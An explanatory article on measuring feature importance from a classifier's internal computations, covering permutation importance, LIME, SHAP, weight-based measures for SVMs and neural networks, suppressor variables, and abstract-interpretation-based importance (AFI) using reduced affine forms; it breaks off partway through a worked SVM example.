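# Measuring feature importance from a classifier's internal computations

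## What does it mean to measure importance from inside a classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applicants into good and bad credit risks, or emails into spam and non-spam. A feature importance measure scores how much each input feature (an applicant's age, a word in an email) matters to the result. People use these scores mainly to check whether a classifier depends on something it should ignore. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. Importance scores for one post showed that the result depended on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them from the atheism group.

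A classifier computes a score from numerical features, then compares the score with a threshold to produce a label. For example, a classifier with two features might compute the score $0.5x_1 - x_2$ and give a positive label when the score is above zero. The input (0.8, 0.1) then has a score of 0.3 and a positive label. Raising the second feature to 0.3 lowers the score to 0.1 without changing the label, while raising it to 0.5 lowers the score to −0.1 and makes the label negative. So a feature can change the score substantially without changing the label, but when the score is close to the threshold, even a tiny change in it can change the label.

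With more than two classes, a classifier typically computes one score per class and picks the largest. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain the score of one chosen class before softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Ribeiro and colleagues explain the probability instead. Accuracy depends only on the final labels. Two importance measures can therefore disagree simply because they are based on different stages of the computation.

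### Varying the inputs, or reading the calculation

The best-known measures change a classifier's inputs and observe its outputs. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, calls such methods black-box because they use only the outputs the classifier returns when queried. Three of them remain in common use, according to *XAI-Arena* (2026).

Permutation feature importance (PFI) is the loss of accuracy when one feature's values are shuffled across a dataset. The procedure in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, part of the manual for a popular Python library, is to measure accuracy on the intact data, shuffle one column several times, and subtract the average accuracy on the shuffled copies. (The manual uses "score" for the accuracy figure, which is a different quantity from the score defined above.)

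LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, explains one prediction at a time. It generates many altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. It uses the linear model's coefficients as the importance scores.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between the classifier's output for one input and its average output among the input's features. Features are added to the calculation one at a time, with averages used in place of those not yet added. A feature's SHAP value is the change in output when it is added, averaged over every possible order. Computing exact values for $d$ features takes $2^d$ evaluations, over a million for 20 features, so software usually uses sampling or shortcuts for particular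 kinds of model.

Other measures use the numbers that a classifier stores or produces while computing its score, such as its weights, the slopes of the score, or shares of the score passed backward from the output to the inputs. In *Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines*, Pal, Ranzato and colleagues compute abstract feature importance (AFI) from a single symbolic run over a whole region of inputs. Camburu calls such methods white-box. They require access to the model and must be adapted to each new architecture, but they are less exposed to a weakness of querying, where a pattern linking inputs to outputs may not reflect how the classifier works.

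These approaches overlap somewhat. For a linear model with weights $w_j$ and independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - \mathrm{E}[x_j])$, the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. Anyone who knows the weights and the means can calculate it without querying the model.

### Global or local, effect or performance

Global importance is the importance of a feature over the whole input space. Local importance is its importance for one input or a small region around it. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give a strict version of the global notion. Take every pair of possible inputs that differ only in feature $j$, and find the largest gap between the outputs:

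$$R_j = \sup_{x_{-j} = x'_{-j}} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

Here $x_{-j}$ is all the features except $j$. If $R_j$ is zero, feature $j$ doesn't matter anywhere in the input space. Much of the literature uses "global" in a weaker sense. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), for example, describes global methods as explaining how a model behaves on average for a given dataset. With a hundred features, any dataset covers only a tiny part of the input space, so the two senses can give very different results.

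The other distinction is between a feature's effect on the output and its contribution to accuracy. An effect-based measure records how far the score (or another output) moves when the feature changes. A performance-based measure records how much accuracy is lost without the feature's information, so only this kind needs true labels. Terminology varies here too. Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018), in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, reserve "feature importance" for performance and call everything else a feature effect. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer "model reliance" for how much a model depends on a variable to achieve accuracy.

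The difference is easy to see in a bad classifier. Suppose the true labels are coin tosses. The classifier with score $0.5x_1 - x_2$ is right about half the time, and shuffling either feature doesn't change that, so PFI is close to zero for both. Yet the second feature moves the score twice as far per unit as the first. The PFI values correctly reflect that neither feature helps predict the labels, but an applicant who wants to know what would reverse a decision needs to know how each feature affects the score.

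Redundant features cause a similar split even when the predictions are perfect. Raskutti and colleagues consider two features that are always equal, and a model that averages them, $f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$. The function depends on both features. For example, $f(0,0) = 0$ but $f(2,0) = 1$. But a model refitted without one of them would predict just as well, because the other carries the same information.

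Pal and colleagues place the four measures as follows.

| Measure | Scope | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| PFI | global | performance |
| LIME | local | effect |
| SHAP | local | effect |
| AFI | global or local | effect |

Researchers have adapted most of these standard forms. *midr* (2025) describes the common practice of averaging absolute SHAP values over a dataset to get a global figure, while Casalicchio and colleagues break PFI down into contributions from single observations. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applies the same averaging over orders to a model's loss, which yields a global, performance-based measure.

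### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) stores some of its training points and scores a new input by its similarity to them. For an input $z$ the score is

$$s(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, y_i\, k(x_i, z) - b$$

where $x_i$ is a training point, $y_i$ is its label (+1 or −1), $w_i$ is a weight fixed in training, and $b$ is a constant called the bias. The label of $z$ is the sign of $s(z)$. Points with zero weight drop out of the sum, and those that remain are the support vectors. Training picks the boundary that leaves the widest margin to the nearest training points. For more than two classes, the usual approach is to train several two-class SVMs and let them vote.

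The function $k$, the kernel, measures similarity. Pal and colleagues work with the three most common ones:

- linear: $k(x, z) = x \cdot z$, the sum of the products of matching features;
- polynomial: $k(x, z) = (x \cdot z + c)^p$, for a chosen constant $c$ and power $p$;
- radial basis function (RBF): $k(x, z) = e^{-\gamma \lVert x - z \rVert^2}$, which equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster for larger $\gamma$.

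The score $0.5x_1 - x_2$ used above comes from their smallest example. It has a linear kernel, a bias of zero, and two support vectors, (−0.5, 1) with label −1 and (0.5, −1) with label +1, each of weight 0.5. Substituting these into the formula and collecting terms gives one coefficient per feature. The formula generally doesn't simplify this way with the other two kernels, because the features pass through a power or an exponential before the sum.

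### Neural networks

A neural network reaches its score through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer (a neuron) takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$h_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i W_{ji}\, x_i + c_j\Big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \max(0, a)$$

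The values $h_j$ are the inputs to the next layer, and the last layer outputs the scores. Without the ReLUs, the network would be equivalent to one weighted sum of the features, however many layers it had.

The gradient of the score lists, for each feature, the rate at which the score changes when that feature alone changes very slightly. Software computes all these rates together by applying the chain rule backward through the layers. The gradient of a linear score equals the weights for every input, but a network's gradient differs from input to input because a small change in the features can switch a ReLU on or off.

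### Reasons to look inside

One reason is that the data may be missing or unsuitable. PFI needs a labelled dataset. SHAP needs a set of background inputs to average over, and Pal and colleagues note that the results of both can vary greatly with the dataset. AFI needs only the trained SVM and a range for each feature, so it works without a dataset, even when the correct labels are not yet known.

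Measuring importance from inside the classifier can also be faster. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, Pal and colleagues computed AFI for an RBF SVM in 0.48 seconds. LIME took 9.82 seconds, and PFI took about 25,000 seconds, or seven hours. Much of the gap between AFI and PFI is due to the size of the dataset, since PFI reruns the SVM on all of it for every feature and every shuffle. On a credit dataset of 1,000 people, PFI took about six seconds and AFI took 0.02.

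A symbolic run can also cover every input in a region, including combinations that appear nowhere in the data. Someone worried about unusual or manipulated inputs wants these combinations included, but they may not suit someone who wants to know what matters for the actual population, because some of them can never occur. In the example with two equal features, the input (2, 0) is impossible. PFI has the same problem, because shuffling one of two matched columns creates such inputs.

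### Why nonlinear calculations are hard to divide

A linear score is a sum of contributions, one from each feature. At the input (0.8, 0.1), the first feature contributes 0.4 to the score $0.5x_1 - x_2$ and the second contributes −0.1. The two contributions add up to the full score of 0.3, and neither depends on the value of the other feature.

Nonlinear steps mix the features. For a polynomial kernel with $c = 0$ and $p = 2$, the similarity between a support vector at (1, 1) and an input $z$ is $(z_1 + z_2)^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2 + 2z_1z_2$, and the last term depends on both features. Sarpong and Commey study the bare product $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where it equals 1. Starting from (0, 0), raising either feature alone leaves the product at 0, so the feature raised second gets credit for the whole increase. SHAP averages over the two orders and gives each feature a half. Starting from (1,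 0), only the second feature changes, so it gets all the credit. Both attributions are valid for their respective starting points.

For the product $x_1 x_2$, the gradient gives yet another result. Both of its entries are 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), where they add up to twice the score. ReLUs raise the same difficulty. The score $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ stays at 0 when only one feature rises from 0 to 1, and reaches 1 when both do.

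Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that the meaning of its numbers depends partly on the chosen starting point or dividing rule. These choices matter a lot in practice. In one comparison they cite, of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that agreement would not prove much either, since two methods can agree and both misdescribe the model.

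Seeing a classifier's internal computations isn't enough to determine how much each feature contributed to the output. In $x_1x_2$, for example, every step is visible, but nothing determines how much of the product is due to $x_1$. Measures based on these computations therefore need an additional choice at each nonlinear step, usually a linear approximation or a fixed rule for dividing the result among the inputs.

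## When can importance be read from a model's weights?

A linear score, $s(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d - b$, has no nonlinear steps, so raising feature $j$ by one unit changes the score by exactly $w_j$. This makes the size of the weight, $|w_j|$, an obvious measure of importance. AFI ranks a linear SVM's features in the same order when all the features have the same range. Near a given input, though, even the feature with the largest weight may be unable to change the label.

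The size of a weight also depends on units. If income in dollars has a weight of 0.00002, measuring it in thousands of dollars raises the weight to 0.02 without changing any prediction. *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (Zien, Krämer and colleagues, 2009) points out that rescaling can therefore give a feature any importance without changing the model. The usual remedy is to standardise the features by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each weight then gives the effect of a change of one standard deviation. Standardising before training also changes the SVM, because training penalises large weights and a feature with large values needs only a small weight to have a big effect.

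### Recursive feature elimination

In *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002) used weights to choose genes for a diagnostic test. Their first dataset recorded the activity of 7,129 genes in patients with one of two types of leukaemia, with 38 patients for training and 34 for testing. A practical test can measure only a few genes, so they looked for a small set that still separates the two types.

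They ranked genes by squared weight. Training a linear SVM means minimising $J = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$ while keeping the training points on the correct side of the boundary. Setting one weight to zero changes $J$ by $\tfrac{1}{2}w_i^2$, which serves as an estimate of how much the solution depends on that feature. The estimate is only good for removing one feature at a time, so the procedure retrains after each removal:

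1. Train a linear SVM on the remaining features.
2. Square each weight.
3. Remove the feature with the smallest square and return to step 1.

The last feature left after repeated elimination ranks first. Guyon and colleagues show why retraining matters with an example of five features, two of them copies of $x_1$ and three of them copies of $x_2$. Copies share the weight, so each copy of $x_1$ might get 1/4 and each copy of $x_2$ only 1/6. Picking the top two from this first round selects both copies of $x_1$ and no copy of $x_2$. With retraining after each removal, removing one copy of $x_2$ raises the weights of the other two to 1/4. Removing another leaves a single copy with weight 1/2, so the next feature removed is a copy of $x_1$, which leaves one copy of each.

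On the leukaemia data, an SVM using 8 or 16 genes chosen this way classified all 34 test patients correctly. The comparison method, which scored each gene separately by the difference between its averages in the two groups, made one error at best, with 64 genes. An SVM using all 7,129 genes made five. A simpler classifier also made no errors with 64 of the SVM's genes, so the choice of genes mattered more than the choice of classifier. These numbers are small, and the figures are for whichever gene count did best on the test patients. Guyon and colleagues report only 84% confidence that the SVM's genes give fewer errors.

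In their second dataset, of 62 colon samples, the normal samples contained more muscle tissue than the tumours, so a classifier could separate the two without detecting anything about cancer. The highest-ranked smooth-muscle gene came 5th in the gene-by-gene ranking, 1st when the elimination procedure used a least-squares classifier, and 41st when it used an SVM. Guyon and colleagues suggest that the SVM ranked muscle genes lower because an SVM's boundary depends on borderline cases, which here included samples that did not fit the muscle pattern. With only 31 training samples, however, the SVM also ranked a muscle gene first.

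Recursive elimination finds a small set of features that work well together, but it doesn't measure how much each one matters. A gene may rank low only because another gene carries the same information. Guyon and colleagues found that a slight change in the feature set often produced a completely different ranking.

Even without elimination, correlated features make individual weights somewhat arbitrary. If two features are always equal, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give identical scores. *FRI* (Pfannschmidt, Göpfert and colleagues, 2019) therefore computes a range for each weight. It trains one linear SVM, then finds the smallest and largest $|w_j|$ among all linear classifiers with about as low a training error and sum of absolute weights. In the example, both ranges run from 0 to 1, so either feature can replace the other. If a feature's range starts above zero, every good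 linear classifier needs that feature. Useless features also get maximums slightly above zero by chance, so *FRI* compares each maximum with those of shuffled features.

### Suppressor variables

A large weight doesn't show that a feature carries information about the label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two sensors recording brain activity. The first picks up the signal of interest $u$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance:

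$$x_1 = u + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in size, although $x_2$ alone predicts the label no better than chance. A feature like $x_2$, which helps only by cancelling noise in another feature, is called a suppressor variable.

The suppressor can even get the larger weight. In a second example by Haufe and colleagues, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the second has 0.04, which is sampling noise. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 with weights in the ratio 1 to 2. The second channel gets the larger weight because the shared noise is much weaker there.

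These weights accurately describe the classifier. Raising $x_2$ by one lowers the score by one, and a fault in the second sensor would ruin the predictions. But it is a mistake to treat the weights as evidence about the brain. Haufe and colleagues give the extreme example of a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. The paper calculates what several popular measures give for a two-feature problem of this kind, and most fail this test. PFI also fails, even though it measures performance. Shuffling $x_2$ replaces $d$ with the disturbance $d'$ from some other row, so the score becomes $u + d - d'$ and accuracy falls.

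Haufe and colleagues' remedy for linear models is to replace each weight with the covariance between the feature and the score:

$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, s(x)) = \sum_k \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_k)\, w_k$$

They call the result an activation pattern. In the two-sensor example the score equals $u$, which is independent of $d$, so $a_2 = 0$ and only the first sensor gets any importance. They tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The original weights had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.76 with the true pattern, depending on how training penalised large weights. The converted weights had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99.

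The covariance of each channel with the true label did equally well in that simulation, without any classifier. This suggests that an activation pattern describes the data as much as the model, which is a drawback of the conversion. Suppose a credit classifier has zero weight on age and a positive weight on years in work. Because age is correlated with years in work, it gets a nonzero $a_j$ although the classifier never uses it. Someone checking whether the classifier uses age should look at the weight. The pattern is more useful for studying which features go with the label, which is why studies of brain data such as *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* apply the conversion.

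*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a nonlinear example with three features, $x_1 = u_1 + d$, $x_2 = u_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and a label equal to the sign of $u_1u_2$. The ideal score is $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, in which the disturbance $d$ cancels. Its slope with respect to $x_3$ is $x_1 - x_2 - 2x_3 = u_1 - u_2$, which is rarely zero, so gradients and LIME assign importance to $x_3$, the suppressor.

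PatternLocal starts from a local linear explanation such as LIME's. It then computes the covariance of each feature with that linear model's output, giving more weight to training examples near the input. In the example, the suppressor's importance falls to almost zero. PatternLocal also did better than the other methods tested on a benchmark of images with simple shapes hidden in noise. It needs enough training data near the input, which may be scarce when there are many features.

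Examining features one at a time also avoids suppressors, since a suppressor by itself has no association with the label. But this misses interactions, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example of two features that are important only together. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes that explanations for images mostly follow visually prominent structure, such as watermarks and sharp edges, rather than information about the label.

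### SVMs with nonlinear kernels

An SVM stores a weight for each support vector, and these weights combine into one coefficient per feature only if the kernel is linear. Expanding a polynomial kernel also gives coefficients for products of features. With 100 features, there are 5,050 products of two and 171,700 products of three. The RBF kernel corresponds to infinitely many such terms, so they can't all be written out.

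Guyon and colleagues extend recursive elimination to this case by keeping the training-point weights fixed and recomputing every similarity without feature $j$. The resulting change in the training objective is

$$DJ(j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{h,i} w_h w_i\, y_h y_i \left[k(x_h, x_i) - k(x_h^{(-j)}, x_i^{(-j)})\right]$$

where $x^{(-j)}$ is the point $x$ with feature $j$ removed. For a linear kernel this reduces to half the squared weight. They tried it on a problem where the label depends on the signs of two features jointly, with 50 irrelevant features added. From 40 training examples, a polynomial SVM picked out the correct two features in 28 of 30 trials.

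The Feature Importance Ranking Measure (FIRM), by Zien and colleagues, avoids weights per feature altogether. The first step is to find the average score among inputs where feature $j$ has the value $t$. The second is to measure how much that average varies as $t$ changes:

$$q_j(t) = \mathrm{E}[s(X) \mid X_j = t], \qquad Q_j = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[q_j(X_j)]}$$

If the average score is the same at every value of the feature, $Q_j$ is zero. This happens with the suppressor in the two-sensor example, because knowing $d$ doesn't change the expected value of $u$.

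FIRM needs no labels, but it does need the distribution of the inputs, which is rarely known, and estimating all the conditional averages from data is usually infeasible. Zien and colleagues therefore derive an approximation for normally distributed features with mean zero, which needs only their covariances and the slopes of the score at the average input:

$$Q_j \approx \frac{1}{\sigma_j}\left|\sum_k \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_k)\, \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_k}(0)\right|$$

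Here $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of feature $j$. The slopes of an RBF SVM can be computed from its support vectors. For a linear score, the approximation is exact. It equals the size of the activation pattern divided by $\sigma_j$, so changing a feature's units no longer changes its importance.

Zien and colleagues tested FIRM on artificial DNA sequences. They planted the sequence GATTACA in 2,500 of 5,000 random strings, usually with one letter altered, and trained an SVM to detect it. The SVM's weights for seven-letter sequences didn't distinguish GATTACA from random ones. The full sequence rarely appeared intact, so the SVM had put its weight on shorter fragments. FIRM identified GATTACA clearly, because strings that contain it also contain those fragments.

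However, averaging can hide the importance of features that matter only in combination. If the score is $x_1x_2$ and each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average score is zero for any fixed value of either feature, so FIRM gives both features an importance of zero. FIRM can assess the product $x_1x_2$ as a feature in its own right, but only if the user chooses to test it.

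Vidovic, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Importance Measure for Non-linear Learning Algorithms*, generalise FIRM into the Measure of Feature Importance (MFI):

$$S_{\phi,f}(t) = \mathrm{E}[s(X)\,\phi(X) \mid f(X) = t]$$

The function $f$ selects the feature in question, and $\phi$ sets what form the explanation takes. To explain one image, they set $\phi(X) = 1$ and let $t$ be the value of a pixel in that image. The result is FIRM's average score $q_j$ at that value, which makes it a local importance. For global importance they use a version based on covariance:

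$$S^{+}_{\phi,f}(t) = \mathrm{Cov}[k(s(X), s(\cdot)),\, l(\phi(X), \phi(\cdot)) \mid f(X) = t]$$

In this formula, $k$ and $l$ are similarity functions that compare the scores and the features of different inputs. They are separate from the SVM's own kernel. When $\phi(X) = X$ and $f$ is constant, the measure compares whole images, so it can detect pixels that matter only in combination.

MFI needs a sample of inputs and their scores, again without labels. Vidovic and colleagues used 1,000 samples because the running time grew very quickly with sample size. For an RBF SVM and a neural network that distinguished handwritten threes from eights, the most important pixels were those that would close the gaps in a three to make an eight. Blurring the top-ranked pixels reduced accuracy faster than blurring random ones, but a random order is a fairly weak baseline.

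### Weights along paths in a neural network

A neural network does have weights attached to its inputs, but each input influences the score through many paths. Two well-known formulas combine the weights along these paths for a network with one hidden layer. They are named after G. David Garson and Julian Olden. Let $W_{ji}$ be the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and $v_j$ the weight from that unit to the score. Garson's formula divides the size of each unit's outgoing weight among the inputs in proportion to the sizes of their incoming weights:

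$$G_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j |v_j|} \sum_j |v_j|\, \frac{|W_{ji}|}{\sum_k |W_{jk}|}$$

Olden's formula multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products with their signs:

$$O_i = \sum_j W_{ji}\, v_j$$

The two can disagree completely. Take a network with the score

$$s(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The first input has a path with product $1 \times 1 = 1$ and another with product $1 \times (-1) = -1$, so Olden's formula gives it $1 - 1 = 0$. The second input gets $1 + 1 = 2$. Garson's formula ignores the signs and gives each input one half.

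Which formula is right depends on the input values. At (2, 1) both hidden units are active and the score is $3 - 1 = 2$. Raising $x_1$ to 3 gives $4 - 2 = 2$, so the first input has no effect, which matches Olden's formula. At (1, 2) the second unit is off and the score is 3. Raising either input by 0.5 raises the score to 3.5, which matches Garson's equal split. Neither formula accounts for which units are active, so a single number per input can't be right at both points.

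*Neural Gaussian Mirror for Controlled Feature Selection in Neural Networks* (Xing, Gui and colleagues, 2020) extends the signed sum to any number of layers by multiplying the weights along each path from an input feature to the output and adding the products. In a ReLU network, the gradient at a particular example is the same sum taken only over paths whose units are all active.

Xing and colleagues use the sum to select features with a limited rate of false positives. They replace feature $j$ with two noisy copies, one with random noise added and one with the same noise subtracted, and train the network on these. If $L_j^+$ and $L_j^-$ are the path sums for the two copies, they compute

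$$M_j = |L_j^+ + L_j^-| - |L_j^+ - L_j^-|$$

A useful feature tends to get similar sums for both copies, so $M_j$ is large and positive. For a useless feature, $M_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values estimates how many large positive ones are due to chance. If 40 features score above some threshold and 2 score below the negative of that threshold, about 5% of the 40 are probably false positives.

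In *ScAtt*, Liu, Butler and colleagues (2024) tested a weight-based ranking against existing biological knowledge. They trained a network to tell whether brain cells came from people with Alzheimer's disease, then ranked genes by a score calculated from its weights. The top-ranked genes included more that were already linked to the disease than those from seven other models. Two of the seven were neural networks whose genes were ranked in the same way, and Liu and colleagues' network was also the most accurate on most cell types, so part of the advantage probably comes from the better model.

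### Decision trees

A decision tree has no weights, but it stores the tests it uses to split the data, such as whether age is above 40. Impurity importance is calculated from these splits. A group's impurity is zero when all its examples have the same label and highest when the labels are evenly mixed. With two classes, a common formula is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of one class. A feature's importance is the total reduction in impurity from all the splits that use it, with each split weighted by the share of training examples that reach it. This needs little computation beyond training, but it favours features with many different values. A yes/no feature can split a group in only one way, while a feature with 100 values can split it at 99 thresholds, and the best of 99 useless splits will usually look better than a single useless one. An applicant's ID number can therefore seem important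 only because it fits chance patterns in the training data. Computing PFI on new data usually reveals this, since shuffling the ID numbers there reduces accuracy little or not at all.

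## How does abstract interpretation turn an SVM's calculation into importances?

AFI gets one number per feature from a symbolic run of the SVM's calculation, even when the SVM has no single weight for each feature. The symbolic run uses abstract interpretation, a technique developed for checking ordinary software. Patrick and Radhia Cousot formalised it in the late 1970s, and compilers and bug-finding tools use it to establish facts about every possible run of a program without trying every input.

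### Calculating with descriptions

Abstract interpretation replaces each operation in a program with one that works on descriptions of numbers, such as their signs, instead of exact values. For example, if $x$ is negative and $y$ is positive, then $xy$ is negative. The sum $x + y$ could have either sign, so its description is "unknown". Applying these operations to a description of the program's inputs gives a description of its result.

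Let $V(a)$ be the set of values that a description $a$ covers, and let $f^\sharp$ be the counterpart of an operation $f$. The counterpart is sound if its result covers every value that $f$ can produce from the values in $a$:

$$\{f(x) : x \in V(a)\} \subseteq V(f^\sharp(a))$$

It is complete if the two sets are equal, so that the result covers no impossible values. Soundness alone is easy, since always answering "unknown" is sound. It is harder to stay sound while covering as few impossible values as possible.

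AFI uses SAVer, a tool that Ranzato and Zanella (2019) introduced in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, originally to prove that small changes to an input can't change its label. SAVer computes a set of values that includes the SVM's score for every input in a region. If all the values are positive, every input in the region gets the positive label. If some are positive and others negative, SAVer returns "don't know", because the set may include scores that no input in the region produces. Urban and Miné knew of no other verification method for SVMs when they wrote *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021).

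### Why intervals fail

The most obvious way to describe a set of numbers is with an interval. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends, so $[2, 4] + [-3, 2] = [-1, 6]$. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends. Both rules are complete when the two quantities vary independently.

Interval operations stop being complete when the same quantity appears twice. If $x$ lies in $[-c, c]$, then $x - x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives $[-2c, 2c]$. An interval stores only its two endpoints, so interval arithmetic treats $x - x$ as the difference between two unrelated quantities with the same range. Similarly, $x \cdot x$ becomes $[-c^2, c^2]$, although a square can't be negative.

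A smaller region doesn't necessarily reduce the overestimate relative to the true range. *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic* (Stolfi and de Figueiredo, 2003) evaluates $x(10 - x)$ for $x$ in $[3, 5]$. Interval arithmetic gives $[15, 35]$, which is five times as wide as the true range, $[21, 25]$. For $x$ in $[3.9, 4.1]$, the result is much narrower but still five times as wide as the true range. In a long calculation, the overestimates from successive steps tend to multiply.

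This is a serious problem for SVMs, because each feature appears once for every support vector. Take a linear SVM with support vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), labels +1 and −1, weights of 0.5 and no bias. Its score is

$$s(z) = 0.5(z_1 + z_2) - 0.5(z_1 - z_2)$$

which simplifies to $z_2$. Suppose the first feature lies in $[-1, 1]$ and the second in $[0.5, 1]$. The score is then between 0.5 and 1, so the label is always positive. Interval arithmetic on the unsimplified formula gives $[-0.5, 2]$, which leaves open the possibility of a negative label.

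For linear kernels, Ranzato and Zanella avoid the problem by collecting terms first, so that each feature appears only once. This isn't possible with an RBF kernel. For an RBF SVM trained on the Adult income data, Pal and colleagues tried to prove that changing a person's numerical features by up to 5% of their range would leave the label the same. They succeeded for 2.4% of the people in the test set using intervals, and for 94.8% using the reduced affine forms described below.

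Intervals also have a drawback specific to measuring importance. The result $[-0.5, 2]$ does not show how much of its width is due to each feature.

### Affine forms

Affine arithmetic solves both problems for linear calculations. It represents a quantity as a central value plus multiples of noise symbols, which are variables between −1 and 1. An interval becomes its midpoint plus its half-width times a new noise symbol. For example, a quantity $x$ in $[2, 5]$ becomes $3.5 + 1.5\epsilon_1$. Subtracting $x$ from itself gives exactly zero, because the coefficients of $\epsilon_1$ cancel. A second, unrelated quantity with the same range gets its own noise symbol and becomes $3.5 + 1.5\epsilon_2$. Subtracting it from $x$ gives $1.5\epsilon_1 - 1.5\epsilon_2$, which correctly ranges from −3 to 3.

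Adding two affine forms means adding the coefficients of matching symbols, and multiplying a form by a constant means multiplying every coefficient by that constant. Both operations are complete, apart from rounding error.

In the SVM above, the two features become $\epsilon_1$ and $0.75 + 0.25\epsilon_2$. The score is

$$0.5(\epsilon_1 + 0.75 + 0.25\epsilon_2) - 0.5(\epsilon_1 - 0.75 - 0.25\epsilon_2) = 0.75 + 0.25\epsilon_2$$

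This expression ranges from 0.5 to 1, which proves that the label is always positive. It also shows how the features contribute to the score. The term $\epsilon_1$ no longer appears because the first feature has no effect.

The coefficients get their meaning from what Stolfi and de Figueiredo call the fundamental invariant of affine arithmetic. At any point in the calculation, a single choice of values for the noise symbols makes every affine form equal to the true quantity it represents. In an SVM, the input determines the features' symbols, with $\epsilon_i$ equal to −1 when feature $i$ is at the bottom of its range, 0 in the middle and 1 at the top. The coefficient of $\epsilon_i$ in a linear score is therefore the change in the score when feature $i$ moves from the middle of its range to the top.

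### Reduced affine forms

Squaring or exponentiating an affine form usually gives something that isn't a sum of multiples of noise symbols. Affine arithmetic then substitutes a linear approximation and adds a new noise symbol to cover the error. A nonlinear SVM needs at least one new symbol per support vector. With 5,000 support vectors and 50 features, it would add at least 5,000 symbols that don't correspond to any feature, and every later step would have to process them.

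Ranzato and Zanella therefore use reduced affine forms (RAFs), which collect all these errors in one term. For $n$ features, a RAF is

$$a_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \epsilon_i + a_r \epsilon_r, \qquad a_r \ge 0$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the noise symbol of feature $i$, and $a_r\epsilon_r$ is the error term. The number of coefficients stays at $n + 2$ however many support vectors there are. The range of values a RAF covers is

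$$\Big[\,a_0 - \sum_i |a_i| - a_r,\;\; a_0 + \sum_i |a_i| + a_r\,\Big]$$

For example, $1 + \epsilon_1 + 1.5\epsilon_2 + 0.5\epsilon_r$ covers values from −2 to 4. In a shared error term, errors from different steps can only add up, even where they would really have cancelled. The size of the term also depends on how the tool approximates products and exponentials.

### The definition of AFI

Pal, Ranzato and colleagues (2022), in *Abstract Interpretation-Based Feature Importance for SVMs*, a preprint of the paper they published in 2024, were the first to use these coefficients as importances. The procedure is:

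1. Choose a region by giving each feature a range, and write each feature as a RAF with its own noise symbol.
2. Carry out the SVM's calculation on these RAFs, which gives a single RAF for the score.
3. Take $|a_i|$, the absolute value of the coefficient of $\epsilon_i$, as the importance of feature $i$.

The importance is global if the region is the whole input space and local if the region is smaller. The definition excludes the error term because all the features influence it.

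The example in the paper is the linear SVM introduced earlier, with support vectors (−0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), labels −1 and +1, weights of 0.5 and a bias of zero. Both features range over $[-1, 1]$, so their RAFs are simply $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$. The similarities to the two support vectors are:

$$(-0.5, 1)\cdot(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2) = -0.5\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$$

$$(0.5, -1)\cdot(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2) = 0.5\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2$$

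Applying the weights and labels gives the score:

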